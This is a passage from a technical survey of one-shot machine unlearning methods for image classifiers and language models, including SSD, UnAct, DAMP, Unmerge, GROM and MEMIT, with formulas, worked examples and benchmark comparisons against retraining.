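| 1 | 86.0 | 86.6 | 86.2 |
| 5 | 86.4 | 86.9 | 86.3 |
| 7.5 | 86.5 | 85.4 | 86.6 |
| 10 | 86.6 | 82.5 | 86.5 |

Forgetting a few bad records helped, but forgetting many did more harm than the errors had done. Schoepf and colleagues attribute this harm to the large changes needed and the lack of any repair step. The two smaller networks were damaged much less, so the damage depends on more than the share of data forgotten.

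Part of SSD's sensitivity comes from its code. *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning* (Lanyon, Finke and colleagues, 2025) found that the reference program averages the gradients within each batch of images before squaring them, whereas the definition squares each image's gradient first. For two images with gradients of 3 and −1, the average of the squares is 5, but the square of the average is 1. Because opposing gradients cancel, a weight's computed importance depends on the batch size and on which images share a batch.

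Batch size can greatly affect retain accuracy, so a published value of α means little without it. When Muizz and colleagues removed the class "baby" at the usual α = 10 and λ = 1, their ResNet-18 had a retain accuracy of 72.8% with batches of 64 images, 6.1% with batches of 256 and 2.0% with batches of 512. With α = 50 and batches of 64, settings they had chosen on other classes, its retain accuracy was 77.3%.

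### Versions without labels and with depth-aware strength

SSD needs the correct label of every forget image to compute its gradients. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2024), in *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning*, removed that requirement with a variant called LFSSD. It measures a weight's importance by how strongly the weight affects the size of the network's output:

importance = average of |∂‖f(x)‖² / ∂w|

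Here f(x) is the network's list of scores for image x, and ‖f(x)‖² is the sum of their squares. The selection and shrinking steps stay the same. For example, a company could use LFSSD on a catalogue of copyrighted pictures without labelling them or knowing which ones the network had seen.

In a sweep over α for the CIFAR-100 rocket class, the edit failed at both the low and high ends of the range. Before editing, the ResNet-18 had 76.3% accuracy on the retain data and 80.9% on the forget data.

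| α (with λ = 1) | Retain accuracy (%) | Forget accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 74.7 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 75.7 | 0.0 |
| 25 | 76.1 | 0.0 |
| 50 | 76.3 | 71.9 |

The choice of value between 5 and 25 makes a difference of at most 1.6 points. These values don't carry over to SSD, because LFSSD averages the size of the gradient while SSD averages its square. If a weight's gradients are typically ten times as large on the forget set, its ratio is about 10 in LFSSD and about 100 in SSD.

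Both methods apply one threshold to the whole network, although later layers hold more of the detail that distinguishes one class from another. *FiCABU* (Cho, Choi and colleagues, 2025) adapts SSD to layer depth in two ways. It multiplies α and λ by a factor that rises from 1 at the output layer to 10 at the input layer, so early layers change less. It also edits the network from the output backwards, checks forget accuracy at a few points, and stops once that accuracy falls to chance. The checks reuse signals stored during the first pass, and the method requires no training.

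On CIFAR-20, SSD cut ResNet-18's average retain accuracy from 96.95% to 92.28%. Depth scaling alone raised the result to 92.58%, and early stopping alone raised it to 93.07% while cutting computation by 87.5%. Skipping the early layers thus preserved more accuracy than editing them less. FiCABU, which combines the two methods, made a bigger difference on a small processor that stores weights as 8-bit integers, where SSD lowered retain accuracy by 8.1 points and FiCABU lowered it by 3.9. Cho and colleagues included only classes that SSD forgot, so these averages exclude its failures to forget.

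### UnAct and edits of a fixed breadth

All these versions of SSD compute gradients. UnAct, which Muizz and colleagues released in October 2026, only runs the forget images forward through the network and records how its internal units respond. In ResNet-18, these units are the 512 channels of the last block. Each channel detects some pattern and passes one number to the classifier.

In each round, the program picks a fixed share of the channels, those with the highest average response to the forget images, and multiplies their incoming and outgoing weights by a factor γ below 1. It then ranks the channels again on the edited network. Weakened channels usually drop in the ranking, so later rounds mostly weaken new ones.

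For CIFAR-10, the selected settings were the top 1% of channels, γ = 0.01 and 20 rounds. Each round selects six channels, so the total is at most 120 of the 512, whether the user supplies one forget image or 5,000. SSD's threshold has no such limit, because the number of weights that pass it depends on gradients estimated from the forget images. An unlucky sample can cause a large share of the network's weights to pass the threshold.

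Weakening only some of the channels can still badly damage the network. With the same γ as the selected CIFAR-100 setting, weakening half the channels in each of 20 rounds left the network 75 points from retraining. At the selected settings, UnAct also changed a larger share of all weights than SSD did: 4.8% compared with 3.6% on CIFAR-10, and 2.2% compared with 0.2% on CIFAR-100.

UnAct's score also doesn't account for the retained classes, so a channel that responds to every class would rank high. But the top channels were fairly specific. On CIFAR-10, the top quarter of channels carried 84% of the total response to the forget images and 19% of the response to the others. On CIFAR-100, where more classes share the same 512 channels, the figures were 64% and 25%, so the edit removes more of the response the model uses to recognize the other classes.

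The method needed a different score for a vision transformer. Ranking units by how strongly they responded left the forgotten class almost intact, because each unit reaches the classifier through a shared signal and a strong response doesn't necessarily raise the class's output. Muizz and colleagues instead scored units in the last four blocks by how much they raised that output. They tested only one network of each type, so the score may need adapting again for other architectures.

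### Forgetting a class from all its images or only a few

Muizz and colleagues compared UnAct with SSD and LFSSD on five classes from each dataset, which they chose before the experiments. They removed one class at a time and supplied all its training images. On ResNet-18, all three methods reduced forget accuracy to zero. The average distances to the retrained model, in points, were:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-20 | CIFAR-100 |
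|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| LFSSD | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| UnAct | 0.08 | 0.80 | 1.15 |

When a full class is forgotten with well-chosen settings, accuracy gives little reason to prefer one method over another. The methods differed far more on the transformer. SSD averaged 33.7 points from retraining, and its retain accuracy fell to 9.57% when the forgotten class was ships. UnAct averaged 11.5 points from retraining, and its retain accuracy was 85.3% on its worst class. UnAct was safer, but its average retain accuracy was still 6.5 points below the retrained model's, a large loss for forgetting one class in ten. SSD was closer to retraining than UnAct on two of the five classes.

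In a second experiment, the methods had to remove the same classes after seeing only some of their images. SSD and LFSSD still received importance values from the full training set, so they had more information than UnAct. All three kept the settings chosen for full classes. These are the average distances on CIFAR-10:

| Forget images supplied | SSD | LFSSD | UnAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.9 | 84.3 | 1.7 |
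| 5 | 89.9 | 67.1 | 0.2 |
| 25 | 85.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 33.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 25.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5,000 (whole class) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Despite their large average losses, SSD and LFSSD barely changed the network when forgetting some classes and ruined it when forgetting others. On CIFAR-10, SSD lost up to 85 points of retain accuracy when forgetting a single class, and LFSSD lost up to 86. Across 125 ResNet-18 runs on the three datasets, UnAct never fell more than 2.45 points below the retrained model.

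LFSSD caught up quickly as the number of images grew. On CIFAR-100, it was closer than UnAct from five images onwards (0.44 points against 1.37). On all three datasets, SSD came near its best result only when it used the whole class.

Muizz and colleagues also tuned SSD's α separately for each number of images, using the retrained models to find the best value between 5 and 50. With 500 CIFAR-10 images, this cut the distance from 51.4 to 8.9 points. With five images, the distance fell only from 89.9 to 87.5, so a badly chosen α within that range was not the main problem.

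The ceiling on ratios may be one cause of the collapses. Five images are 0.01% of the training data, so ratios can reach 10,000 instead of 10, and a few unusual pictures can push many weights far over any threshold in the range. Batch averaging probably makes this worse, because gradients cancel less in a batch of five than in the batches of 256 used to compute the full importance. If the gradients were pure noise around zero, every ratio would be about 50 times too high. The search covered only batches of 64 or more, so the result may partly reflect a flaw in SSD's code rather than its basic idea.

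The comparison also leaves out adaptive SSD, the version most likely to avoid a collapse. For five images, its rule would change only about 0.01% of the weights, or roughly 1,100 in ResNet-18. An edit that small would probably leave the network working, but it might not remove the class.

Using five examples to remove a whole class makes sense if a developer wants a classifier to stop recognising something and has few pictures of it. It would be the wrong response to a person who asks a company to delete five photographs of ships, because the network should still recognise other ships. If the developer knows which class to block, the trivial edit with the −10,000 bias needs no images.

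### How much depends on the training run

The UnAct study used one training seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights and the order of the examples, so every edit on a given dataset started from a copy of the same trained network. Muizz and colleagues also chose the settings using the same test images on which they reported accuracy, which tends to make all three methods look better than they are. However, the ResNet-18 settings also worked on three classes that were not used to choose them.

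Testing on a single training seed is a serious limitation for SSD in particular. Lanyon and colleagues trained 75 ResNet-18 networks for each of their image tasks, changing only the seed, and applied each unlearning method ten times to every network with the same settings. In full-class forgetting on CIFAR-20 and CIFAR-100, SSD's retain accuracy had an average variance of 120 between training seeds, or a standard deviation of about 11 points. The standard deviation was about 3 points for LFSSD and about 0.2 points for three fine-tuning methods that train on retained data.

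SSD's variance differed greatly between classes, so a few unstable classes probably account for much of the average variance. Some of the spread may also come from applying one α to every network, but users who copy published settings do this too.

Repeating an edit on one network cannot reveal this spread. If a researcher trains I networks and runs the edit J times on each, the variance of the average result is

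(variance between training seeds + variance between edit runs ÷ J) ÷ I

A larger J reduces only the second term. Correctly implemented SSD always makes the same edit to the same network, so that term is zero. A results table can therefore show an error of ±0.00 even if another training run would have ended in collapse. Lanyon and colleagues estimate that measuring SSD's average retain accuracy with a 95% confidence interval one point wide would take nearly 2,000 trained networks.

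Lanyon and colleagues also reran both methods with the importance calculation corrected. LFSSD's standard deviation in retain accuracy fell from about 3 points to a quarter of a point. SSD's fell only from about 11 to 10, and its forget accuracy became much less stable, with a standard deviation of about 21 points. They had kept the α that suited the old code, so this doesn't show how well a retuned SSD would work.

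With a spread this large, the gap between 0.29 points for SSD and 0.08 for UnAct on full CIFAR-10 classes is too small to rank them. The gap with five images is far larger and appeared on all three datasets, so it probably isn't due to an unlucky seed alone. UnAct's spread between training runs is unknown. It never collapsed ResNet-18, but that result comes from only three trained networks.

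## Removing directions and subtracting weight vectors

SSD shrinks individual weights, and UnAct weakens whole channels. Both work best when other classes hardly use the parts of the network that recognise the forgotten class. But a picture of a ship may raise one channel's activation and lower another's, and both channels may also respond to trucks. The pattern across the channels can be specific to ships even if no single channel is. Projection edits change the weights so that a layer stops responding to that kind of pattern.

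### Removing a direction from one layer

A layer receives a list of numbers x, its input activations, and multiplies it by a weight matrix W. A pattern across that list is a direction, u, which is a list of the same length scaled so that its squared entries add up to 1. The product u·x measures how strongly x contains the pattern. The edit is

W′ = W(I − s·uuᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix, uuᵀ is the matrix that picks out the part of x along u, and s is the edit strength. The new layer gives the output W(x − s(u·x)u), as if someone had subtracted s times that part from the input first. At s = 1 the layer ignores the pattern completely. At s = 0.5 it responds half as strongly, and above 1 the response changes sign. Inputs perpendicular to u are unaffected at any strength.

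To find u, a program runs the model on forget and retain examples, records the activations, and looks for directions that are strong in the forget data and weak in the retain data. The two sets of activations usually overlap. Suppose a layer has two inputs, the average retain example is (1, 0), and the average forget example is (0.6, 0.8). One choice for u is the whole forget average, (0.6, 0.8). Another is only the part perpendicular to the retain average, which is (0, 0.8), or (0, 1) when scaled to length 1.

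| Direction removed | s | Retained example (1, 0) becomes | Forget example (0.6, 0.8) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole forget average | 0.5 | (0.82, −0.24) | (0.3, 0.4) |
| Whole forget average | 1 | (0.64, −0.48) | (0, 0) |
| Whole forget average | 2 | (0.28, −0.96) | (−0.6, −0.8) |
| Forget-specific part | 0.5 | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| Forget-specific part | 1 | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0) |
| Forget-specific part | 2 | (1, 0) | (0.6, −0.8) |

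Removing the whole average shifts the retained example by 0.6 × s, while removing only the specific part leaves it unchanged. At s = 1, the second edit also makes the forget example resemble a weak retained one. This is sensible because a retrained network would also have to classify a ship using features learned from other classes. In a real network, even this edit loses some accuracy, since individual retained images vary around their average and many have some component along u.

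### Finding the directions

Kodge, Saha and Roy (2024), in *Deep Unlearning*, built an early version of this edit for forgetting whole classes. Their method runs a small sample of forget and retain images through the network. At each layer, it uses singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of the activations in each set. It removes from the forget directions whatever they share with the retain directions, then changes the weights to suppress the rest. On ImageNet, a vision transformer lost about 1.5% of its accuracy on the retained classes and recognised under 1% of the images of the forgotten class. The method used up to ten times fewer samples than the methods it was compared with.

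The edit in *ESC* needs no retained data and only one pass through the forget images. It collects the features that the network passes to its final classifier for those images, finds their strongest directions, and removes the top few per cent completely. Without retained data, the program can't separate the specific part of a direction from the shared part, so the first three rows of the table above apply to it. The shared part can be large. In the network that the paper examines, the features of any two classes have a cosine similarity above 0.5, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means the same direction.

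In these tests, the edit removed a tenth of the classes. The drop in accuracy on test images varied widely between networks.

| Network and dataset | Retain: untouched (%) | Retain: ESC (%) | Forget: untouched (%) | Forget: ESC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-CNN, CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 10.7 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 79.7 | 74.2 | 78.5 | 0.5 |
| Vision transformer, Tiny ImageNet | 90.2 | 90.6 | 90.3 | 0.0 |

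The transformer had been pre-trained on a much larger image collection, which may have given it features that separate the classes more cleanly. The ResNet-18 lost 5.5 points, compared with 0.8 for retraining. A second version of the method recovers about half of that loss by learning which entries of each direction to remove, but it uses gradient descent, so it isn't a one-shot edit.

The number of directions removed is a poor predictor of the damage, evidently because most of them matter little to the classifier. In a test on CIFAR-100, the researchers combined retain accuracy and forgetting into one score out of 100. The score was 96.5 when the edit removed 1.7% of the directions and still 93.0 when it removed half.

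Another test had ESC forget a random tenth of the CIFAR-10 images. Its average gap to retraining was the smallest of all the methods compared, but the edited network still classified 100% of the "forgotten" images correctly, against 95.6% for the retrained network. Randomly chosen images share no distinct pattern to remove, so the gap was probably small because the edit barely changed the network.

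### DAMP and depth

Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, edit the network at several depths. Their method, DAMP, came out in April 2026. It divides a network into five stages and edits the weights that follow each one:

1. For each class, average the inputs to those weights over the class's training images. The result is the class prototype.
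2. Subtract from the forgotten class's prototype everything that a weighted sum of the retained prototypes can reproduce. Scale what is left to length 1 and call it u.
3. Train a small linear classifier, or probe, to tell forget images from retained ones using the activations at that stage, and measure its accuracy, a, on held-out images.
4. Apply W(I − s·uuᵀ) with s = (2a − 1) × stage number ÷ 5.

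The factor 2a − 1 is 0 if the probe does no better than guessing and 1 if it is always right. If the probe is 80% accurate at stage 2, the strength there is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. At stage 5, a probe with 95% accuracy gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The formula protects the early layers, which all classes share, because the probe usually separates the classes less well there and the stage number is low. To forget several classes, the program finds one direction for each class and removes all the directions together.

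DAMP takes all its measurements from the original network and doesn't recompute the prototypes as the edit changes the inputs to later layers.

With one class to forget, DAMP reduced forget accuracy to zero in all twelve combinations of network and dataset. Its retain accuracy was within 0.6 points of a retrained network's in ten of them, and 2.2 and 4.5 points lower in the other two. Forgetting several classes at once was harder. The table compares DAMP's retain accuracy (in per cent) with that of a network whose scores for the forgotten classes were masked so that it could never predict them. Forget accuracy was zero for DAMP, masking and retraining.

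| Network | Classes forgotten | Untouched | Retrained | Masked | DAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer network | 2 of 10 (CIFAR-10) | 89.7 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 90.3 |
| Five-layer network | 5 of 100 (CIFAR-100) | 67.6 | 68.1 | 68.0 | 67.4 |
| Five-layer network | 10 of 200 (Tiny ImageNet) | 54.8 | 54.7 | 54.9 | 34.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 2 of 10 (CIFAR-10) | 84.6 | 88.0 | 89.4 | 83.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 5 of 100 (CIFAR-100) | 59.6 | 59.6 | 60.0 | 60.8 |
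| ResNet-18 | 10 of 200 (Tiny ImageNet) | 53.3 | 53.2 | 53.5 | 52.1 |

On CIFAR-10, the retrained and masked networks were more accurate than the untouched one because they had fewer wrong answers to choose from, but DAMP gained little from this.

The 20-point loss on Tiny ImageNet has a plausible geometric cause. The five-layer network's classifier has only 128 inputs, but 190 classes remain, so their prototypes can probably reproduce any pattern across those inputs. If so, step 2 leaves only rounding error, and the edit removes arbitrary directions from the classifier. ResNet-18, whose classifier has 512 inputs, lost only 1.2 points.

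Masking matches or beats DAMP in five of the six rows, so accuracy alone gives little reason to use DAMP, which is more complicated. The argument for DAMP depends on whether it removes more from the hidden layers, which masking does not change.

The formula for s is meant to leave nothing to tune, but Hatami and colleagues raised the strength by hand in some runs. For the transformer on Tiny ImageNet, they added 3.0 to s at every stage. With s between 3 and 4, the edit reverses the response along u and makes it two to three times as large, instead of removing it. The transformer kept 37.4% retain accuracy after forgetting ten classes, compared with 37.5% before. Even a very strong edit can have little effect on retain accuracy if the retained data has almost no component along u.

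### Subtracting a task vector

Task arithmetic, which Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues introduced in 2022, treats all the weights of a model as one long vector. To forget something, an engineer fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forget data alone and records how far each weight moves. This difference, v, is the task vector. Fine-tuning makes the copy better at the forget data, so the edit moves the original model the opposite way:

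W′ = W − c·v

The coefficient c is the edit strength. At c = 1, the edited weights are as far from the original weights as the fine-tuned weights are, but in the opposite direction.

Task arithmetic needs a training loop to obtain v, so it is not strictly a one-shot edit, even though v is then applied in a single subtraction. It carries the same risk to accuracy as a one-shot edit because no repair training follows the subtraction. For example, fine-tuning on pictures of trees may also strengthen features that help to recognise flowers, and subtracting v would then weaken those features.

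Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026) tested this on ResNet-50 image classifiers in *UNMERGE*. Training for five passes through the 2,500 forget images took only about four seconds on one GPU. But even with the best coefficients, the edited networks lost between 1 and 13 points of retain accuracy or still recognised up to 26% of the forget images. Larger coefficients pushed retain accuracy towards chance. A refinement called NegMerge made little difference. It fine-tunes three copies of the network at different learning rates, keeps only the weight changes whose signs agree, and subtracts their average.

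### Unmerge

Tang and colleagues' own method, Unmerge, which they released in September 2026, avoids fine-tuning on the forget data. It starts from V, the total change in a layer's weights during training, and looks for a part of it, F, that accounts for the forget data. The program records the layer's inputs on forget and retain images and finds a small set of leading directions for each. It then chooses F to make this sum small:

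‖(V − F)P_f‖² + λ‖F·P_r‖² + γ‖F‖²

P_f and P_r are matrices that keep only the part of an input along the forget and retain directions, respectively. The first term measures how much of the response to the forget directions would remain, the second measures how much F would change the response to the retain directions, and the third measures the size of F. The coefficients λ and γ scale the last two terms. The edited weights are W′ = W − c·F.

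The exact solution treats each forget direction according to its overlap with the retain directions, σ, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Along that direction, the edit removes V's response with strength

s = c ÷ (1 + γ + λσ²)

For a network trained from scratch, Tang and colleagues set V equal to W, which reduces the edit to the projection formula from the start of this section, with a separate s for each direction. For a network fine-tuned from a public checkpoint, the edit affects only what the network learned during fine-tuning. The table uses their settings of c = 2.5, λ = 5 and γ = 0.5 for two versions of the method on such a network.

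| Overlap with retained data (σ) | Strength (s) | Response left along the direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.67 | −67% |
| 0.6 | 0.76 | 24% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 62% |

The overlap penalty protects accuracy. When Tang and colleagues removed both it and the size penalty and retuned c, a score on which 1 means a perfect match with retraining fell by between 0.04 and 0.51 across six test cases. Adding back only the overlap penalty recovered nearly all of the loss.

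The program approximates the solution with 100 quick optimisation steps on a small matrix, without going back to the images. The approximation makes little difference for two of the three versions. The results of the third, which takes the directions along which the forget activations vary most, depend on stopping after those 100 steps. With the same settings, the exact solution leaves that version's forget accuracy almost unchanged.

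#### Why the edit over-corrects

A strength of 1 would remove a direction completely. The first row of the table uses a strength of about 1.7, which reverses the response instead of cancelling it. Tang and colleagues attribute the higher strength to forget signal outside the captured directions. These versions keep at most 16 directions per layer, and the rest of the signal still reaches the classifier.

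Suppose the captured directions add 6 to the score for "oak", everything else adds 3, and the best rival class scores 2. At s = 1 the captured part drops to 0, but "oak" still scores highest, 3 to 2. At s = 1.67 the captured part becomes −4, which outweighs the 3 that the edit couldn't remove, so the total falls to −1 and the network predicts the rival class.

This edit corrects only some of the directions it should, and over-correcting those makes up for missing the others. A full Newton step already has the right length, so it doesn't need over-correction. But raising the strength from 1 to 1.67 multiplies the squared disturbance to retained data by about 2.8. Over-correction can also distort the model's behaviour on the forget images in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. In one test, Unmerge with one direction per class came within 0.12 points of the retrained model's forget accuracy,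 but its predicted probabilities on those images were further from the retrained model's than those of any other method compared.

#### Accuracy compared with retraining

The table gives results for ResNet-50 networks fine-tuned from a public checkpoint. The CIFAR-100 figures are averages over three groups of five classes, and the Tiny ImageNet figures are for ten classes of dogs and cats. The test images appear to include the forgotten classes, so the right comparison is the retrained network, not the untouched one.

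| Method | CIFAR-100: forget (%) | CIFAR-100: test (%) | Tiny ImageNet: forget (%) | Tiny ImageNet: test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.0 | 80.5 | 0.0 | 74.5 |
| Task arithmetic | 2.3 | 72.8 | 0.3 | 62.6 |
| Kodge and colleagues' projection | 0.3 | 77.6 | 1.9 | 63.9 |
| Unmerge, directions of most variation | 0.1 | 79.3 | 0.7 | 72.1 |
| Unmerge, one direction per cluster | 0.1 | 78.3 | 0.0 | 73.4 |
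| Unmerge, one direction per class | 0.7 | 76.9 | 0.0 | 73.6 |

The best version of Unmerge came within about a point of retraining on both datasets. Its advantage over the older projection method is large on Tiny ImageNet but uncertain on CIFAR-100. When Tang and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 test with three training seeds, the projection method scored 0.974 and the best version of Unmerge scored 0.972, where 1 matches retraining.

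Networks trained from scratch were harder to edit. On the dogs and cats, the version based on variation cut accuracy on the retained training images from nearly 100% to 83.7% and left accuracy on the forget images at 4.6%. The version with one direction per class left these at 97.9% and 0.5%. No version was best in every case. Tang and colleagues chose the settings by comparing the edited networks with retrained ones, but forget accuracy alone was usually enough to set the coefficient, c. The smallest c that brought forget accuracy down to 1% or less was the best value in five of six CIFAR-100 cases and close to the best in the sixth.

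Two findings support editing early layers cautiously, as DAMP does. The overlap between forget and retain directions fell from 0.8–1.0 in the early blocks to 0.4–0.6 in the last. Leaving the first 35 to 40 of the 53 convolutional layers unedited also improved accuracy on the retained data by 2 to 5 points without weakening the forgetting.

Users also need to know which checkpoint training started from. Subtracting a different public checkpoint added the difference between two unrelated pre-training runs to V, and the score fell from 0.94–0.99 to 0.06–0.47. Setting the starting weights to zero and choosing a smaller c avoids the problem with little loss.

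#### Classes and individual images

Unmerge removes what the forget images have in common, which makes it unsuitable for many erasure requests. Tang and colleagues used it to forget half the training images of each of five tree classes and keep the other half. In a network trained from scratch, it reduced accuracy on the forget half to 72.1%, close to the retrained network's 70.6%. But accuracy on the kept half also fell, to 72.4%, compared with 99.9% for the retrained network. On new pictures of trees, accuracy was 45.8%, against the retrained network's 66.4%.

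Overall retain accuracy was still 99.2% despite this damage, because the trees to be kept made up only 2.6% of the retain set. When the images to be forgotten were 2,500 drawn at random from all classes, the edit instead removed too little. The network still classified 99.6% of them correctly, compared with 74.9% after retraining.

### Subtraction in language models

Overlap is a greater obstacle in language models. Tang and colleagues tried Unmerge on a three-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned the TOFU questions about fictitious authors. The forget and retain directions overlapped by about 0.9, and the edit made the model forget both sets of authors at the same rate. The edit became selective only after they removed the top 1,024 retain directions from the forget activations. The remaining directions carried so little of the weight change that c had to be 64. Utility fell from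 0.666 to 0.630, compared with 0.650 for the retrained model. A statistical test on the forget questions no longer detected a difference between the edited and retrained models. These results come from a single run, with settings tuned against the retrained model.

Batorski and colleagues tested plain task arithmetic alongside GROM on MUSE, a benchmark that checks, among other things, whether a model can still recite news articles or Harry Potter novels. In the table, higher scores mean the model recites or knows more.

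| Corpus and model | Reciting the forget text | Knowledge of the forget text | Knowledge of the retained text |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, untouched | 58.3 | 62.9 | 54.3 |
| News, task arithmetic | 77.4 | 58.8 | 47.9 |
| News, retrained | 20.8 | 33.3 | 53.8 |
| Books, untouched | 99.6 | 58.3 | 67.0 |
| Books, task arithmetic | 99.3 | 35.6 | 62.6 |
| Books, retrained | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |

On the books, subtraction made the model much worse at answering questions about the novels but left its ability to recite them almost intact. On the news articles, recitation increased, as one would expect from adding the vector rather than subtracting it. These results are therefore better evidence against the particular vectors and coefficients used than against task arithmetic in general. Knowledge of the retained text still fell by 6.4 points on the news articles and 4.5 on the books, so an edit can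 reduce utility without achieving its purpose. Computing and applying the edits took 18 and 27 minutes respectively, presumably nearly all of it spent on the fine-tuning that produces the vector.

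## Solving for the edit in one step in language models

Task arithmetic needs a fine-tuned copy of the model for every edit. GROM, which Batorski and colleagues released in August 2026, avoids that by solving an equation for the weight change.

### The equation

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token, a layer with weight matrix W receives a list of numbers, x, and passes on Wx. GROM collects x at s positions where the model should forget the next token and stacks these lists as the columns of a matrix, X_f. It does the same at r positions in the retained text to get X_r. Another matrix, D, has one column per forget position and holds the desired change in the layer's output there. The program then looks for the matrix P, to be added to W, that makes this sum as small as possible:

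(w_r/r)‖PX_r‖² + (w_f/s)‖PX_f − D‖² + μ‖P‖²

The first term is the average disturbance to retained outputs, the second is how far the forget outputs miss their target, and the third penalises large edits. The numbers w_r, w_f and μ set how much each term counts. The sum has a single lowest point:

P = (w_f/s) D X_fᵀ A⁻¹

A = (w_r/r) X_r X_rᵀ + (w_f/s) X_f X_fᵀ + μI

X_fᵀ is X_f with its rows and columns swapped, I is the identity matrix, and A⁻¹ is the inverse of A. Up to a factor of 2, A is the curvature of the sum, so the formula is a Newton step. The step is exact because the sum is quadratic in P.

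This example uses the two-input layer from the previous section, with a retained input of (1, 0) and a forget input of (0.6, 0.8). The layer's only output is the logit of a word to forget. Both weights are 1, μ is 0.1 and the target is −10. A then has rows (1.46, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.74), and the formula gives P = (−0.71, −10.35). The logit falls by 8.7 on the forget input and by 0.7 on the retained one. The table also covers a doubled target and a forget input of (0.96, 0.28), which overlaps more with the retained one.

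| Overlap of the two inputs | Retain weight w_r | Target | Change on forget input | Change on retained input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1 | −10 | −8.7 | −0.7 |
| 0.60 | 1 | −20 | −17.4 | −1.4 |
| 0.96 | 1 | −10 | −6.2 | −3.3 |
| 0.96 | 10 | −10 | −4.7 | −0.5 |

When the inputs overlap heavily, the edit erases less of the forget response and disturbs the retained input almost five times as much. Raising the retain weight removes most of that disturbance but leaves more of the forget response in place.

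The target D is proportional to the edit strength, β, and so is P if the layer's inputs stay fixed, so the squared disturbance to retained outputs grows as β². This holds for one layer at a time, because a stronger edit to one layer also changes the inputs to the next.

The solution is exact only for this one-layer problem and for the sampled text. If an ability depends on input patterns that the retained sample lacks, only the size penalty protects it.

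### Where the edit goes and what it aims for

A transformer keeps a running state for each token, a list of numbers that every layer adds to. Each layer adds the output of attention, which moves information between tokens, and the output of a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward block expands its input with one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and maps the result back to the running state with a last matrix, the down-projection. After the final layer, the output head turns the running state into logits.

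GROM's equation assumes that adding P changes what the layer contributes by exactly Px. This holds for the down-projection, the last matrix in the attention part, and the output head, but not for matrices whose output first goes through a nonlinear function, which can magnify or erase the planned change. Batorski and colleagues compared edits to different matrices, using a score that averages forgetting and retention. On a test of hazardous biology, editing the first feed-forward matrix left the score at 0.46, the same as for the untouched model, while editing the down-projection raised it to 0.63. But editing the first feed-forward matrix worked nearly as well on one set of questions about fictitious authors, scoring 0.75 against 0.79 for the down-projection.

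For text that the model should stop reproducing, GROM suppresses the tokens that come next in it. The target for forget position j is

d_j = −β α_j u_j

where u_j is the direction in the running state that most directly raises the logit of the next token. The weight α_j limits the edit to distinctive tokens. It is 1 minus the token's frequency in the retained text divided by its frequency in the forget text, or 0 if that is negative. A name that makes up 0.10% of the forget tokens and 0.02% of the retained ones gets a weight of 0.8, while "the" gets a weight near 0.

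Suppressing tokens does little to stop a model answering multiple-choice questions, because it only has to name an option. For these questions, GROM pushes the layer's output at every forget position towards one fixed random direction, to corrupt the model's internal representation of the subject so that later layers can't use it.

To choose layers for token suppression, the program measures how much each layer directly raises the logits of the forget tokens, subtracts the same measure for the retained text, and picks the block of neighbouring layers with the highest average. In the main tests, these were the last four to six layers. For the hazardous biology, Batorski and colleagues followed earlier work and edited a single layer in the first half of the network.

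The formula for P also gives the exact change in P from leaving out one forget example. The most influential example accounted for 4.2% of the edit's norm when there were 400 examples and 17.3% when there were 40. A company could use this calculation to document how each deletion request shaped the edit, but not to establish whether any trace of the record remains in the model.

### From changing facts to deleting them

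GROM's equation builds on methods for changing facts in language models. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME, which could, for example, make a model say that the Space Needle is in Paris instead of Seattle. ROME treats a down-projection as a lookup table, where the layer's input at the last token of "Space Needle" is the key, k, and its output is the value. Gradient descent finds a new value, v, that makes the model answer "Paris", and a formula gives the weight change that maps k exactly to v while disturbing the outputs for other keys as little as possible. ROME estimates that disturbance from the inputs the layer receives on a sample of Wikipedia text.

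ROME handles one fact at a time. Its successor, MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, presented, solves for thousands together:

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Δ is the weight change, K₁ holds the keys of the facts to change, R is the gap between the wanted and current outputs, and C₀ summarises the inputs on ordinary text. The formula is close to GROM's, which has D in place of R and the retained-text term in place of C₀. But GROM adds the size penalty and takes its targets from the output head, whereas MEMIT runs gradient descent for every fact. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (six in the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J).

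*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as two versions of one objective, to preserve old associations while memorising new ones. ROME must fit the new association exactly, even if that damages other facts, while MEMIT can fall slightly short. The MEMIT researchers tested both methods by writing 10,000 facts into GPT-J. With MEMIT, the model got 96.7% of the new facts right, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 26.6%. ROME, applied to one fact after another, reduced accuracy on unrelated facts to 0.9%.

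MEMIT's advantage depends partly on solving for all the facts together. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied MEMIT to GPT-J one fact at a time and found that accuracy on neighbouring facts fell continuously as the edits accumulated. A developer who makes a separate edit for every deletion request would risk the same decline.

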